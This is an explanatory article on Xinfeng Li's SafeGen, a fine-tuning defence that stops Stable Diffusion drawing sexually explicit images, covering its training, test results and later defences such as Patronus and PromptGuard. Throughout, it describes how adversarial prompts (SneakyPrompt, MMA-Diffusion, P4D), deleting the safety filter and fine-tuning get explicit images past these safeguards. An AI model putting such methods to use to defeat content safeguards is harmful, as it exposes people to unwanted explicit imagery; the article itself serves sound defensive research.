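# Xinfeng Li's work on blocking sexually explicit images from text-to-image models

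## Xinfeng Li and the case for a defence that ignores the prompt

Xinfeng Li is a computer security researcher who studies how AI systems that handle speech, images and text can be attacked or misused. They are the first author of SafeGen, a method for editing a text-to-image model (a program that makes pictures from written descriptions) so that it cannot draw sexually explicit images, whatever the user types. Li earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 2019 and a doctorate in June 2024, both at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. An early version of their homepage lists their laboratory there as USSLAB and their supervisors as Wenyuan Xu, Xiaoyu Ji and Chen Yan. All three are co-authors of SafeGen.

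After the doctorate, Li became a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore and, by their own account, worked there with XiaoFeng Wang and Wei Dong. In 2025 Li won first place in the doctoral dissertation award of the China chapter of SIGSAC, the Association for Computing Machinery's security group. Li has since left NTU for the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), where they started as an assistant professor of data science and artificial intelligence on 3 August 2026, according to the university's notice *Welcome On Board* (2026). Most of the papers Li lists from before SafeGen concern voice assistants and speech recognition, so image generators were fairly new to them.

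### How Stable Diffusion turns words into a picture

For *SafeGen*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a publicly released image generator. It is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing predicted noise step by step. Stable Diffusion does this on a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image, which is faster than working on the full grid of pixels. At each step, a network called the U-Net estimates which part of the current latent is noise. The program subtracts a scaled version of that estimate, adds a little fresh randomness and feeds the result back into the U-Net. After the last step, a decoder turns the clean latent into pixels. Each run can begin from different noise, so one prompt can produce many different pictures.

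The prompt enters through the U-Net's cross-attention layers. A text encoder, CLIP, first converts each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places terms of related meaning near one another. A cross-attention layer then computes keys K and values V from these embeddings, and queries Q from the latent. It compares every query with every key:

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √m)

Here m is the length of the vectors, and softmax converts the match scores into weights that add up to one. The layer outputs MV, the weighted average of the values, so each region of the image takes in information mainly from the words that match it best. A self-attention layer does the same arithmetic, except that Q, K and V all come from the latent. It relates each region of the image to every other region and takes no direct input from the prompt. The prompt still influences it indirectly, because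 the cross-attention layers have already shaped the latent.

One more device makes the picture follow the prompt closely. At every step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (the conditional prediction) and once with a blank in its place (the unconditional prediction), and the program combines the two:

guided noise = unconditional + η(conditional − unconditional)

The unconditional prediction pulls the latent towards something that looks like a real image of any kind. The difference in brackets is what the prompt adds. The guidance scale η, usually 7.5, sets how far to push in that direction; at η = 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction.

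With η at 7.5, the formula becomes 7.5 times the conditional prediction minus 6.5 times the unconditional one, so the unconditional prediction strongly affects the result even though it never receives the prompt. Li and colleagues checked this by altering the unconditional process while holding the text embedding fixed. The pictures came out hard to interpret and far from what the prompt described, and they concluded that a defence could work from the visual side alone. Because the unconditional prediction is subtracted, an edit that reached only that prediction would push the picture away from whatever the edit favoured. SafeGen avoids this by editing self-attention layers, which run in both predictions. If both shift by the same amount, the guided noise also shifts by that amount in the same direction.

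### The defences that existed when SafeGen appeared

Stable Diffusion readily generates nudity because of its training data. Its developers trained it on more than 2.3 billion captioned images from the web, including those that the dataset's creators had marked as potentially inappropriate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) generated 100 images for each of 50 countries, using only the country's adjective and the word "body" as the prompt. A nudity detector flagged 35 percent of the images on average and over 75 percent of those for Japan, although none of the prompts mentioned nudity. The training data had the same bias. Of the 100 training images closest to the Japanese prompt, 90 percent showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 percent across the countries.

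Filters are the simplest remedy. A text filter refuses prompts that contain explicit words. An image filter checks the picture after it is generated. Stable Diffusion comes with one, the "safety checker", which blacks out any picture it classifies as explicit. Neither kind changes the model, so the pictures that pass are the same as the model would produce without a filter.

The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 applied the filter earlier, screening the image–caption pairs in the training data and training a new model on what remained. Li and colleagues say such retraining can take up to 200,000 hours. They found that the new model still produced some explicit images, which they attribute to pictures that the screening missed.

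Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in the same paper, acts during generation and leaves the weights alone. It adds a third noise prediction, conditioned on a written list of twenty unsafe concepts that runs from "hate" and "violence" to "sexual" and "nudity". The program then steers away from that prediction:

guided noise = unconditional + η(conditional − unconditional − γ)

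The safety term γ points from the unconditional prediction towards the unsafe one. It is zero wherever the prompt is not moving the latent towards the listed concepts, so most of a harmless picture should not change. The term is also off during a warm-up period that covers the first steps, while the overall composition takes shape. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings of increasing strength because, they argued, a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits.

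Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) acts on the weights themselves. It is a form of concept erasure, which means changing a model so that it no longer responds to a named concept. Gandikota, Materzynska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and train the edited one to match this target whenever the prompt is the unwanted concept:

new conditional prediction ← unconditional − η(conditional − unconditional)

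The two predictions on the right come from the frozen copy. The equation is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so the edited model learns to move away from the concept instead of towards it, as the original did. In the version Li and colleagues tested, the concept was "nudity" and the training changed the cross-attention layers. Other methods edit the text encoder instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one advantage of these methods: the edited encoder can be reused in any other image model built on CLIP.

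### The argument for leaving the words out of it

SafeGen assumes an adversary who can query the model freely and submit any prompt, including adversarial prompts, which look harmless to a filter but are meant to produce a forbidden image. The defender controls the model's weights. SafeGen does not cover a white-box adversary, who holds the weights and can retrain them, and later work used that access to attack it.

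SafeGen begins its argument with the failings of filters. On an open model, the image filter is a few lines of code that the user can delete, and the paper cites a Reddit tutorial advertised as taking five seconds. Schramowski and colleagues had already noticed an interest in disabling the filter when they found that the public website lexica.art generated images it would have withheld. Filters that stay in place also let images through. The SafeGen team recruited 82 adults to review 100 images that the model had made from adversarial prompts with the filter running. The study found a miss rate of 22.35 percent, though the paper's introduction gives 23.8 percent. The deletion argument is decisive for open models but has little force against a company that runs the model on its own servers. The miss rate depends on where the filter's designers set the threshold. This filter blocked very few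 harmless images, and the SafeGen team suspects that its designers traded some safety for usability.

Li and colleagues also argue that nobody can list all the wording that suggests sex. This matters for SLD and ESD, which, unlike SafeGen, need someone to name the unwanted concept in advance. Erasing "nudity" weakens the response to "naked" too, because CLIP places the two close together. But erasure can miss phrases that the model associates with sex if their embeddings are far from those of the erased terms. Examples include the names of adult film performers and the invented words found by SneakyPrompt, an attack whose first author, Yuchen Yang, is also the second author of SafeGen. SneakyPrompt uses an automated search to find substitutes that keep the sexual meaning and get past the safeguards.

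The paper's direct evidence at this stage is three adversarial prompts, each of which got explicit images past the filter, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SLD and ESD. These prompts prove that gaps exist but give little indication of how common they are, which the paper's larger tests address. The country experiment also supports the premise, because it produced nudity using words that no sensible blocklist would contain.

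A good reply to this premise is that a machine can search for the gaps too. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erase a concept from the cross-attention layers, compute new embeddings from the edited model, erase those as well, and repeat, using three rounds for inappropriate content. Their method needs no human list beyond the starting concept. Li and colleagues cite it among the text-dependent approaches but do not include it in their comparison, so their case against text-based erasure rests on SLD and ESD. Even so, such a search may not remove a concept completely. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between making a model less likely to generate a concept and interfering with the internal guidance that leads to it, and they consider it unclear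 how thoroughly existing methods erase anything. SafeGen's criticism of ESD is close to the second description, because it holds that the edit disrupts the usual link between words and image but leaves the model able to generate the image.

Li and colleagues argue that sexual wording varies without limit but explicit images look much alike, so images are a smaller target than wording. This is the least documented step in their argument, because the paper illustrates the resemblance but does not measure it. The best support is the indirect evidence that SafeGen needs only about 100 sets of training images. The premise is also truer of nudity than of sexual explicitness, a distinction they state plainly. A nude sculpture shares the visual pattern without being explicit, and they concede that SafeGen may censor one. A picture of clothed people can be explicit without showing the pattern. The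 reasoning would not carry over easily to the rest of SLD's list, since "harassment" and "theft" have no common look to remove.

If all this is right, removing the model's ability to draw explicit images makes the wording of the prompt irrelevant. Li and colleagues call such a defence text-agnostic. It still depends on removing that ability without spoiling ordinary pictures of people, which they list as one of their two main design challenges.

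### What text-based methods do better

A text-based defence can preserve the rest of the scene. SLD changes the parts of the latent that drift towards the unsafe concepts and keeps the composition. ESD can treat a request for a nude man as a request for a man. Li and colleagues observe that both methods often put clothes on the figure, whereas SafeGen obscures the explicit image with a blur or a heavy mosaic. When a user's innocent prompt happens to trigger nudity, as in the country experiment, a clothed figure is clearly the better result. The text-based methods are also easier to adjust. Anyone running SLD can add concepts to its list or remove them without retraining the model or collecting pornographic images to train on.

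Participants in the SafeGen user study still judged a considerable share of the SLD and ESD images to be sexually explicit, however. Li and colleagues suggest that adding clothes to the figures had reduced the nudity without removing the sexual content. Erasing a concept can also worsen images of related concepts. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, report that the common method of training a model to treat an unwanted concept as a neutral phrase lowers the quality of images of "woman" and "person" when the concept is "nudity".

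One model can use both SLD and SafeGen, because SLD adds a term to the guidance formula and SafeGen changes the self-attention weights that produce the predictions in it. Li and colleagues propose combining SafeGen with text-based methods such as SLD, partly because SafeGen tends to obscure the whole picture and they hope the text-based methods will reduce this.

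## How SafeGen edits the model and what its tests found

SafeGen is meant to keep Stable Diffusion from generating sexually explicit images without making its other images worse. Li and colleagues do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples. They use explicit photographs paired with censored copies, without captions, and train the model to turn the explicit version into the censored one.

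### The training procedure

The training set has 100 triplets, each consisting of a nude image, the same image under a thick mosaic and a harmless photograph. The nude images come from a public collection of pornography. A separate neural network, Anti-DeepNude, finds the exposed areas and covers them with blocks one twenty-fifth of the image's width and height. Automating this step spared the researchers from viewing and labelling the pornography. The harmless photographs show people in everyday scenes, because the edit is most likely to damage pictures of people.

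Stable Diffusion's encoder turns the three images into latents, and the training program adds random noise to each, using the same noise for the nude and mosaic latents. The U-Net then predicts the noise with an empty prompt in its cross-attention layers, so no words can guide it. The program compares the prediction with a target and adjusts the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in the self-attention layers. The rest of the model, including the cross-attention layers and the text encoder, stays unchanged.

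Li and colleagues chose to edit the U-Net's self-attention layers rather than its convolutional layers because a convolution covers only a small neighbourhood of the image, whereas self-attention can pick out explicit areas of any size. They also report that editing self-attention alone worked better than editing all the layers that do not depend on text.

The targets are as follows:

target for a nude latent = added noise + (noisy nude latent − noisy mosaic latent)

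target for a harmless latent = added noise

The second is what a diffusion model ordinarily learns to predict. The mosaic loss is the squared distance between the network's prediction and the first target, and the preservation loss is the squared distance from the second. Training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = 0.1 × mosaic loss + 0.9 × preservation loss

Training runs for 1,000 steps on one graphics card. The code's published instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *safegen_ccs2024* reproduces, give the same weights and number of steps.

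Li and colleagues chose the heavy weight on preservation after testing five settings. As they raised the mosaic weight from 0.1 to 0.5, the match between harmless prompts and their images got steadily worse. They also describe an upward trend in the removal of nudity, but there is hardly one in their revised table, where the rates are 99.0, 97.6, 99.0, 93.7 and 98.6 percent.

### A worked example with single numbers

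A real latent has thousands of values, and a real diffusion model shrinks the latent as it adds noise. The paper's derivation leaves out the shrinking and just adds the noise. Suppose one value of the nude latent is 0.8, the matching value of the mosaic latent is 0.2, and the noise is 0.5.

The noisy nude value is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the noisy mosaic value is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Given 1.3, an unedited model should predict the noise, 0.5, and subtracting it gives back the nude value, 0.8. SafeGen instead trains the model to predict 0.5 + (1.3 − 0.7) = 1.1. Subtracting 1.1 from 1.3 leaves 0.2, the mosaic value. In effect, the network learns to treat the difference between the explicit picture and its censored copy as more noise to remove.

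The example also shows why the two latents must share their noise. If the mosaic had received noise of 0.3 instead, its noisy value would be 0.5 and the target would be 1.3. Subtracting the target would then leave 0, which matches neither picture. For a harmless image with a value of 0.4, the noisy value is 0.9 and the target is just the added noise of 0.5, so subtracting it restores 0.4.

The arithmetic treats all the steps as one. The mosaic loss as printed in the paper is harder to interpret, because it compares the prediction at each step with the noise added across all steps.

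The edit still holds when a user types a prompt because the U-Net's prompted and unprompted passes use the same self-attention weights, although Li and colleagues describe SafeGen as an edit to the unprompted pass that does not interfere with the prompted one. In the same example, if both passes predict 1.1, the difference between them is zero and the guided prediction is also 1.1. If only the unprompted pass had changed, the usual guidance scale of 7.5 would give 1.1 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 1.1) = −3.4. Subtracting that would leave 4.7, far from both the nude and mosaic values.

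However, training uses only the empty prompt, so the losses don't guarantee that the two passes shift together on real prompts. Only tests with real prompts can show whether they do.

### What the tests measured

Li and colleagues compare SafeGen with eight baselines: the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, SLD at each of its four strength settings, ESD, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the safety filter.

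Three sets of prompts try to draw out explicit images:

- I2P, short for Inappropriate Image Prompts, is a collection of real users' prompts that Schramowski and colleagues assembled to cover subjects such as nudity and violence. The SafeGen team used the 931 sexual ones.
- SneakyPrompt is a set of 400 prompts that the team produced by rerunning the attack of that name. The N version hides the sexual meaning behind natural words and the P version behind invented ones.
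- NSFW-56k has about 56,000 prompts made from pornographic images. A captioning model, BLIP2, proposed several descriptions of each image, and the team kept the one that matched it best.

A fourth set, COCO-25k, tests whether the model still draws ordinary things. It contains 25,000 harmless captions, five for each of 5,000 photographs.

The main measure is the nudity removal rate (NRR), the percentage by which protecthe model reduces the number of exposed body parts that a detector called NudeNet counts in its images. On NSFW-56k the count fell from 4,533 to 27, an NRR of 99.4 percent. The rate is negative when the protected model exposes more than the unprotected one. In the first version of the paper, from April 2024, Li and colleagues reported an NRR of −16.9 percent for buttocks under SLD's weakest setting.

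If the total of 4,533 covers at least one image per prompt, at most about one in twelve of the unprotected model's images showed an exposed body part, which is surprisingly low for prompts that describe pornography.

The second measure, the CLIP score, rates how closely an image matches its prompt. A good defence keeps it high for harmless prompts and low for explicit ones. But a low score is ambiguous, because a figure with clothes added still matches most of its prompt, while a blurred or blacked-out picture matches almost none of it. A defence that destroys the picture therefore rates better on this measure than one that repairs it.

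### The results

The table gives NRR in percent for the three explicit sets, then two measures for harmless images. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and a lower score is better.

| Defence | I2P | SneakyPrompt-N | SneakyPrompt-P | NSFW-56k | Harmless CLIP score | Harmless FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.56 | 20.05 |
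| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.5 | 64.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 24.53 | 18.27 |
| Safety filter | 74.7 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 72.9 | – | – |
| ESD | 63.9 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 74.4 | 23.97 | 20.36 |
| SLD (Weak) | 12.1 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 24.57 | 20.24 |
| SLD (Max) | 82.6 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 73.6 | 23.03 | 27.57 |
| SafeGen | 92.7 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 24.33 | 20.31 |

SafeGen had the highest removal rate on all four prompt sets. In the abstract of the published paper, Li and colleagues give only the best of the four figures, 99.4 percent, which is for prompts written from pornographic photographs, the kind of image SafeGen was trained on. SafeGen did worst on I2P, the prompts that people wrote themselves, where about one in fourteen exposed body parts remained. Its lead over the best rival was also smallest there, at about ten percentage points.

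The CLIP scores support the claim that wording matters little. On NSFW-56k, SafeGen's score stayed between 16.0 and 18.3 whether the prompts were short or long, while the unprotected model scored 25.4 to 27.6. The choice of training images also made little difference. When the team repeated the edit with five random selections of 100 triplets, the number of exposed body parts left on NSFW-56k ranged from 27 to 32.

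The team's SneakyPrompt tests used "re-use" prompts, which an attacker saves from an earlier search and tries again. A fresh search against SafeGen itself would be a harder test. *SafeGuider* (2025), a later paper on another defence, found lower removal rates for SafeGen on other adversarial prompts, between about 59 and 92 percent.

On harmless prompts, SafeGen scores slightly worse than the original model on both measures in the table. It clearly beats SLD (Max), but its FID is almost the same as ESD's. These scores can also miss damage. The developers of SAGE, a later safety method, warn on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that edited models can keep good FID and CLIP scores while losing finer details of what the prompt asked for. They attribute the loss to changes in the text encoder, which SafeGen leaves alone, so SafeGen may not have this problem. Still, neither score would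 reveal much about a small group of damaged pictures among 25,000.

Combining SafeGen with another defence removes more nudity but can lower the CLIP score on harmless prompts. On a sample of SneakyPrompt-N, SafeGen alone removed 92.8 percent. Adding SLD raised this to 95.5 percent at the Weak setting, with no loss in the harmless score, and to 98.2 percent at Max, where the harmless score fell from 24.33 to 22.85. Adding ESD gave 96.0 percent and a harmless score of 24.12, which looks like the better tradeoff for anyone who cares about ordinary pictures.

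### Figures that do not agree

The main table gives 98.2 percent for SafeGen alone on SneakyPrompt-N, the same figure that the combination table gives for SafeGen with SLD (Max). The combination table's figure for SafeGen alone is more than five points lower. The combination test used 200 randomly chosen prompts with three images each. The test of loss weights, reported in a third table, used one image per prompt and found 99.0 percent for SafeGen alone. The April 2024 version has the same overlap. Its main table gives 97.8 percent for SafeGen alone, while its combination table gives 97.8 percent for SafeGen with SLD (Max) and 91.7 percent for SafeGen alone.

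The results for harmless images have a similar overlap. The paper's main comparison lists an LPIPS score of 0.787 for SafeGen. LPIPS measures how different two images look, and lower is better here. The combination table lists 0.787 for SafeGen with SLD (Weak) and 0.805 for SafeGen alone, so a single model may not have achieved both the 98.2 percent and the 0.787.

A smaller problem is that the stated average does not match the tables. A revised text of the paper gives 95.6 percent, but the four removal rates in its table average 97.1 percent. The April version also gives 95.6 percent, but its table averages 96.5. None of this changes the ranking, because even 92.8 percent is well above the 84.2 percent for ESD, the best competing method on that set.

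Anyone repeating the tests should also check which safeguards are active, because the example code on SafeGen's Hugging Face page loads the released weights together with SLD at its Max setting and leaves the safety filter on unless the user edits the code.

### What the participants saw

NudeNet can be wrong, and a mosaic might hide a body part from a detector without making the picture any less sexual to a person. The April version had no user study, which Li and colleagues listed as a limitation. The later version included a study of 82 adults aged 21 to 47, of whom 53 were men and 29 were women.

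SafeGen had a miss rate of 0.07 percent in the same test where the safety filter's was 22.35 percent. That is about six of the 8,200 judgements that 82 people made on 100 pictures.

The study also tested a simpler defence, which used Anti-DeepNude to put a mosaic over nudity in the finished picture. Participants still judged 45.83 percent of those pictures explicit, and they disagreed widely about whether the mosaic helped. SafeGen was trained on pictures censored with the same tool, but it did far better than the mosaics, probably because it tends to obscure much more of the image.

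To measure the opposite error, participants compared 1,500 harmless images with the original model's versions and counted those the defence had wrongly altered. SafeGen's rate was below 1.4 percent. The pasted mosaic did much worse, covering many pictures that contained no nudity. Participants also rated how closely each defence's harmless images resembled the original model's, and SafeGen scored highest, at 8.36 out of 10.

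The printed questions for these two error tests name the defence, so participants knew whose images they were judging. That could hardly explain a gap as wide as 0.07 versus 22.35 percent, but it might affect a count of subtle alterations. Participants also rated how well images matched explicit prompts, and SafeGen's average was 0.16, which is below the minimum of the reported 1 to 10 scale.

### Nudity, explicitness and nude sculptures

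Li and colleagues acknowledge that NRR measures nudity, which is only a stand-in for sexual explicitness. They consider explicitness hard to define because it varies between cultures. They defend the measure by noting that earlier work used it, that they left out body parts such as feet and armpits, and that the results of their user study agree with the detector's. The agreement is convincing for SafeGen but weaker for the comparison between the other methods. ESD and SLD (Max) beat the safety filter on NRR in most of the tests, but participants found more of their images explicit than the filter's.

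The second caveat is over-censorship. SafeGen may obscure nude sculptures, for example. Li and colleagues respond that the harmless part of the training set can include such cases. When they added pictures of "nude sculptures" and "man in beach shorts", the model became better at telling explicit from non-explicit content, though they don't report by how much.

This remedy brings back the listing problem that SafeGen was meant to avoid. Whoever trains the model has to decide which kinds of nudity are acceptable and provide examples of each, including medical illustration, breastfeeding and life drawing. That list is probably shorter than a list of sexual phrases.

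The reported error rate of below 1.4 percent was measured on ordinary harmless prompts, so it is little evidence of how SafeGen handles such cases. The removal tests even include some of them. One of the I2P prompts that the paper presents as adversarial is "The Bather by Bouguereau", a request for a picture in the manner of a nineteenth-century French painter known for his nudes. The appropriate result would be different for a museum than for a children's app, but suppressing the nudity improves SafeGen's NRR score in either case.

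## Later tests of SafeGen and the defences that followed it

SafeGen's weakest published result was on I2P, a set of real users' prompts, where it removed 92.7 percent of exposed body parts. Researchers building newer defences have since compared them with SafeGen, and several of their figures for SafeGen are much worse. Some of the worst are in Li's own later papers.

### SafeGen in other papers' tests

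In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested the released SafeGen model on three sets of prompts. It produced unsafe images for 40 percent of the I2P prompts, the same share as the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The MMA-Diffusion prompts come from an automated attack that adjusts tokens until a prompt contains no explicit words but keeps its sexual meaning. SafeGen produced unsafe images for 10 percent of these, compared with 85 percent for the unprotected model.

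The two I2P results use different measures. The 92.7 percent is a nudity removal rate, based on NudeNet's counts. For the other result, Li and colleagues generated five images per prompt, asked four people to judge them, and counted the attack as successful if any image was unsafe. Under that rule, a defence that fails on one image in ten would fail on about 41 percent of prompts, assuming the five images are independent. People may also object to an image even if a detector finds no exposed body parts in it.

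However, the same rule applied to the unprotected model, which did no worse. The rule could hide an improvement if certain prompts trigger nudity almost every time, because SafeGen might block most of the images from each prompt and still fail once in five. But the rates from an automatic classifier in the same paper also differed little, at 38 percent for the unprotected model and 35 percent for SafeGen. The lowest removal rate in *SafeGuider*, 58.6 percent, was also measured on I2P with NudeNet, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. The detector's threshold, the random seeds and any other safeguards left running could all contribute.

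A separate test by Li and colleagues also gives reason to doubt the 40 percent figure. They found that SafeGen's images initially had low CLIP scores on I2P prompts, and took this as a sign that the defence was working. Such low scores would be surprising if SafeGen produced unsafe images as often as the unprotected model. SafeGen is probably weaker on I2P than its first paper reported, but how much weaker is uncertain.

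Two more papers tested SafeGen on plainly worded explicit prompts. For *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) took their prompts from NSFW-200, a set released with the SneakyPrompt attack, because they considered I2P's sexual prompts low quality. Li is also a co-first author of that paper. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), an outside group, used the same benchmark in *PromptSafe*.

The table below gives the percentage of unsafe results in each test, with one text-based method, either ESD or Unified Concept Editing (UCE), for comparison. UCE changes the matrices through which the prompt's words enter the U-Net, so that a word such as "nudity" has the effect of a harmless word or an empty prompt.

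| Test by | Prompts | Unprotected | SafeGen | Text-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | I2P | 40 | 40 | 9 (ESD) |
| Li and colleagues | SneakyPrompt | 47 | 16 | 5 (ESD) |
| Li and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion | 85 | 10 | 28 (ESD) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Plain explicit | 71.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 (UCE) |
| Yuan and colleagues | SneakyPrompt-N | 52.3 | 15.1 | 3.0 (UCE) |
| Yuan and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion | 82.9 | 6.5 | 11.1 (UCE) |
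| Jing and colleagues | Plain explicit | 72.6 | 2.5 | 13.9 (UCE) |
| *SafeGuider* | I2P | – | 54.1 | 32.4 (ESD) |
| *SafeGuider* | SneakyPrompt | – | 15.0 | 38.5 (ESD) |
| *SafeGuider* | MMA-Diffusion | – | 19.1 | 51.1 (ESD) |
| *SafeGuider* | P4D | – | 70.0 | 77.9 (ESD) |

SafeGen's results on SneakyPrompt are 15 or 16 percent in three papers that each used a different judge, while ESD's range from 5 to 38.5 percent. Whether SafeGen beats text-based erasure therefore depends heavily on how each team set up the text-based method. SafeGen's worst result is on P4D, an attack that adds tokens to the prompt and tunes them towards the forbidden image.

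*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists a removal rate of 92.7 percent for SafeGen on I2P, but this probably doesn't confirm SafeGen's original results. Its figures for SafeGen, ESD, the safety filter and Stable Diffusion 2.1 match the SafeGen team's to the decimal on all four prompt sets. Independent runs would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so the numbers were almost certainly copied from the earlier paper.

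### What the results mean for text-agnostic defence

The SneakyPrompt-N result in *PromptGuard* counts against the argument that a text-agnostic defence copes better with disguised wording. UCE, a text-based method, let through 3.02 percent, while SafeGen let through 15.08 percent. SafeGen also failed about seven times as often on these disguised prompts as on plain ones, although the disguised prompts produced fewer unsafe images in the unprotected model.

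So the wording of a prompt still matters in practice, possibly because unusual wording leads to unusual pictures. SafeGen was trained on about 100 pornographic photographs, and a prompt that leads to a painting or an odd composition may produce a latent too different from those examples for the edited layers to block. That would also explain the weak I2P results, but none of these papers tests it.

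On MMA-Diffusion, however, SafeGen did better, letting through 6.53 percent of attacks to UCE's 11.06 percent. Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second judge, LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess image safety. UCE again did better on SneakyPrompt-N, letting through 9.05 percent of attacks to SafeGen's 21.61 percent, while on MMA-Diffusion SafeGen let through 7.04 percent and UCE 17.59 percent.

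UCE has not performed well in every test. In the test by Jing and colleagues, it let through 13.93 percent of plain explicit prompts, while SafeGen let through 2.49 percent. *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports only a marginal improvement from UCE on I2P, and more unsafe content from ESD than from the unmodified model. UCE also damaged harmless images more than SafeGen did in *PromptGuard*, where it lowered the CLIP score from 26.52 to 25.35, while SafeGen scored 26.56.

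The largest comparison of erasure methods does not include SafeGen, but one of its findings supports the idea behind SafeGen. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a NeurIPS paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They attacked each one with Ring-A-Bell, which searches for adversarial prompts without access to the model's weights. MACE, which trains on unsafe images and suppresses what they show, cut nudity by 91.91 percent, compared with 49.45 percent for UCE.

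Chen and colleagues say MACE is robust because it changes how the model handles images as well as text. But a method that trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts did equally well, at 92.05 percent, and MACE had the worst image quality of the 13 methods. Together, the tests support a narrower claim than SafeGen's: editing the visual side can stop some attacks that text-based erasure misses, but it isn't reliably harder to get around.

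### Violence and other subjects

Yuan and colleagues also retrained SafeGen on violent, political and disturbing images, with a separate model for each category. The retraining barely helped. The share of violent images rose from 30.00 to 30.83 percent and that of disturbing images from 19.50 to 20.33 percent, while that of political images fell from 36.17 to 33.00 percent. This would be expected if SafeGen works only when the forbidden images look alike.

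However, Jing and colleagues report that SafeGen cut violent images from 28.30 to 10.45 percent. They probably ran a different version from the one Yuan and colleagues tested. Jing and colleagues found that SafeGen lowered the CLIP score on harmless prompts by almost two points and took more than five times as long per image as the unprotected model. Yuan and colleagues found no loss in the score and almost no delay, as one would expect from a method that only changes existing weights. The lower rate of violence may have come from a heavier edit that also damaged ordinary pictures.

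*PromptGuard* states in a note to its results that the team retrained SafeGen on their own data, but its appendix describes retraining only for the three non-sexual categories. The 2.20 percent for explicit images may therefore come from the released model. The paper also gives averages of 23.92 percent for SafeGen and 12.54 percent for UCE, but their four category figures average 21.59 and 11.92 percent.

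### Patronus and the problem of fine-tuning

The attacker cannot change the model in any of these tests, but in practice people modify models and share the modified versions. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers five open models, including versions that users had fine-tuned to get around content restrictions. Human reviewers judged 1,500 images, and the fine-tuned versions were especially likely to produce explicit ones.

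Li and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on 200 captioned explicit images to measure how quickly this undoes a defence. ESD lost its protection after about two steps and SafeGen after about ten, although SafeGen's training takes 1,000 steps. The edit had made explicit images hard to generate without removing much of what the model needed to draw them.

Patronus is their attempt at a defence that withstands this. The first stage trains the decoder to output a blank image when it receives the latent of a pornographic image, and to reconstruct ordinary images as before. For the blanks, training compares visual features extracted by another network, VGG-19, because requiring every pixel to be zero did more harm to ordinary images. The trained decoder works like an output filter, but there is no separate piece of code for a user to delete.

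These first latents come from encoding existing photographs and may differ from those the U-Net generates. The team therefore captioned the photographs with a model, gave the captions to the image generator as prompts, and trained the decoder on the resulting latents too. They also trained the U-Net to predict zero noise for unsafe images, which leaves the noise in place.

The next stage prepares both parts for an attack. In each round, the program makes a copy of the protected model and fine-tunes it on unsafe images, as an attacker would, with randomly chosen training settings. It then tests the copy on other unsafe images and calculates a loss, which is high if the copy has begun to draw them. Finally it updates the original:

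protected weights ← protected weights − step size × gradient of the loss at the attacked copy

The program discards the copy and starts again. Over many rounds, the original should move to a point from which fine-tuning makes little progress. An exact gradient would account for how the original's weights led to the copy's, but computing it takes a lot of memory, so the team used the copy's gradient as an approximation. The program also uses a second loss on harmless images and keeps adjusting the balance between the two losses.

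When attacked with prompts alone, Patronus produced unsafe images for 3 percent of I2P and SneakyPrompt prompts and 1 percent of MMA-Diffusion prompts. Its scores on harmless images were almost the same as the original model's. When it blocks a prompt, the image it returns matches the text little better than a black picture does, with a CLIP score on I2P of 16 compared with 15.7.

In the tests, Patronus withstood fine-tuning on up to about 2,000 examples and for up to 500 steps. Beyond that it began to fail, and the protected model occasionally produced unsafe images. Li and colleagues concede that nobody can stop an attacker with unlimited data and computing power, who could discard the protected weights and train from scratch. They say Patronus makes attacks harder, requiring ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to defeat the earlier defences.

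The team also varied the attacker's training settings and attacked the decoder and U-Net separately, assuming each time that the other's defence had already been broken. Patronus withstood all these tests. But the tables for the decoder stop at 50 steps, and in many runs the attacker's error was still falling then. The limit of 500 steps comes from a single stress test, and a more skilful attacker might need fewer.

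### PromptGuard and the safe, realistic picture

When a user asks for something unsafe, SafeGen tends to blur the picture and Patronus blanks it. Yuan and colleagues designed PromptGuard to produce a realistic, harmless picture instead. They modelled it on the system prompt, the standing instruction that developers give a language model before the user's first message. Image generators have no separate place for such an instruction, so PromptGuard adds its own to the end of every prompt.

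The addition is a learned token, a list of numbers that behaves like a word but has no spelling. Training adjusts only those numbers and leaves the image generator unchanged. For each unsafe prompt, the team generated an image and used an editing tool to make a safe version with the same layout. In the sexual category, the editing instruction asked for a fully dressed person. The token is then trained to reduce this loss:

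loss = (1 − λ) × error on the safe picture − λ × error on the unsafe picture

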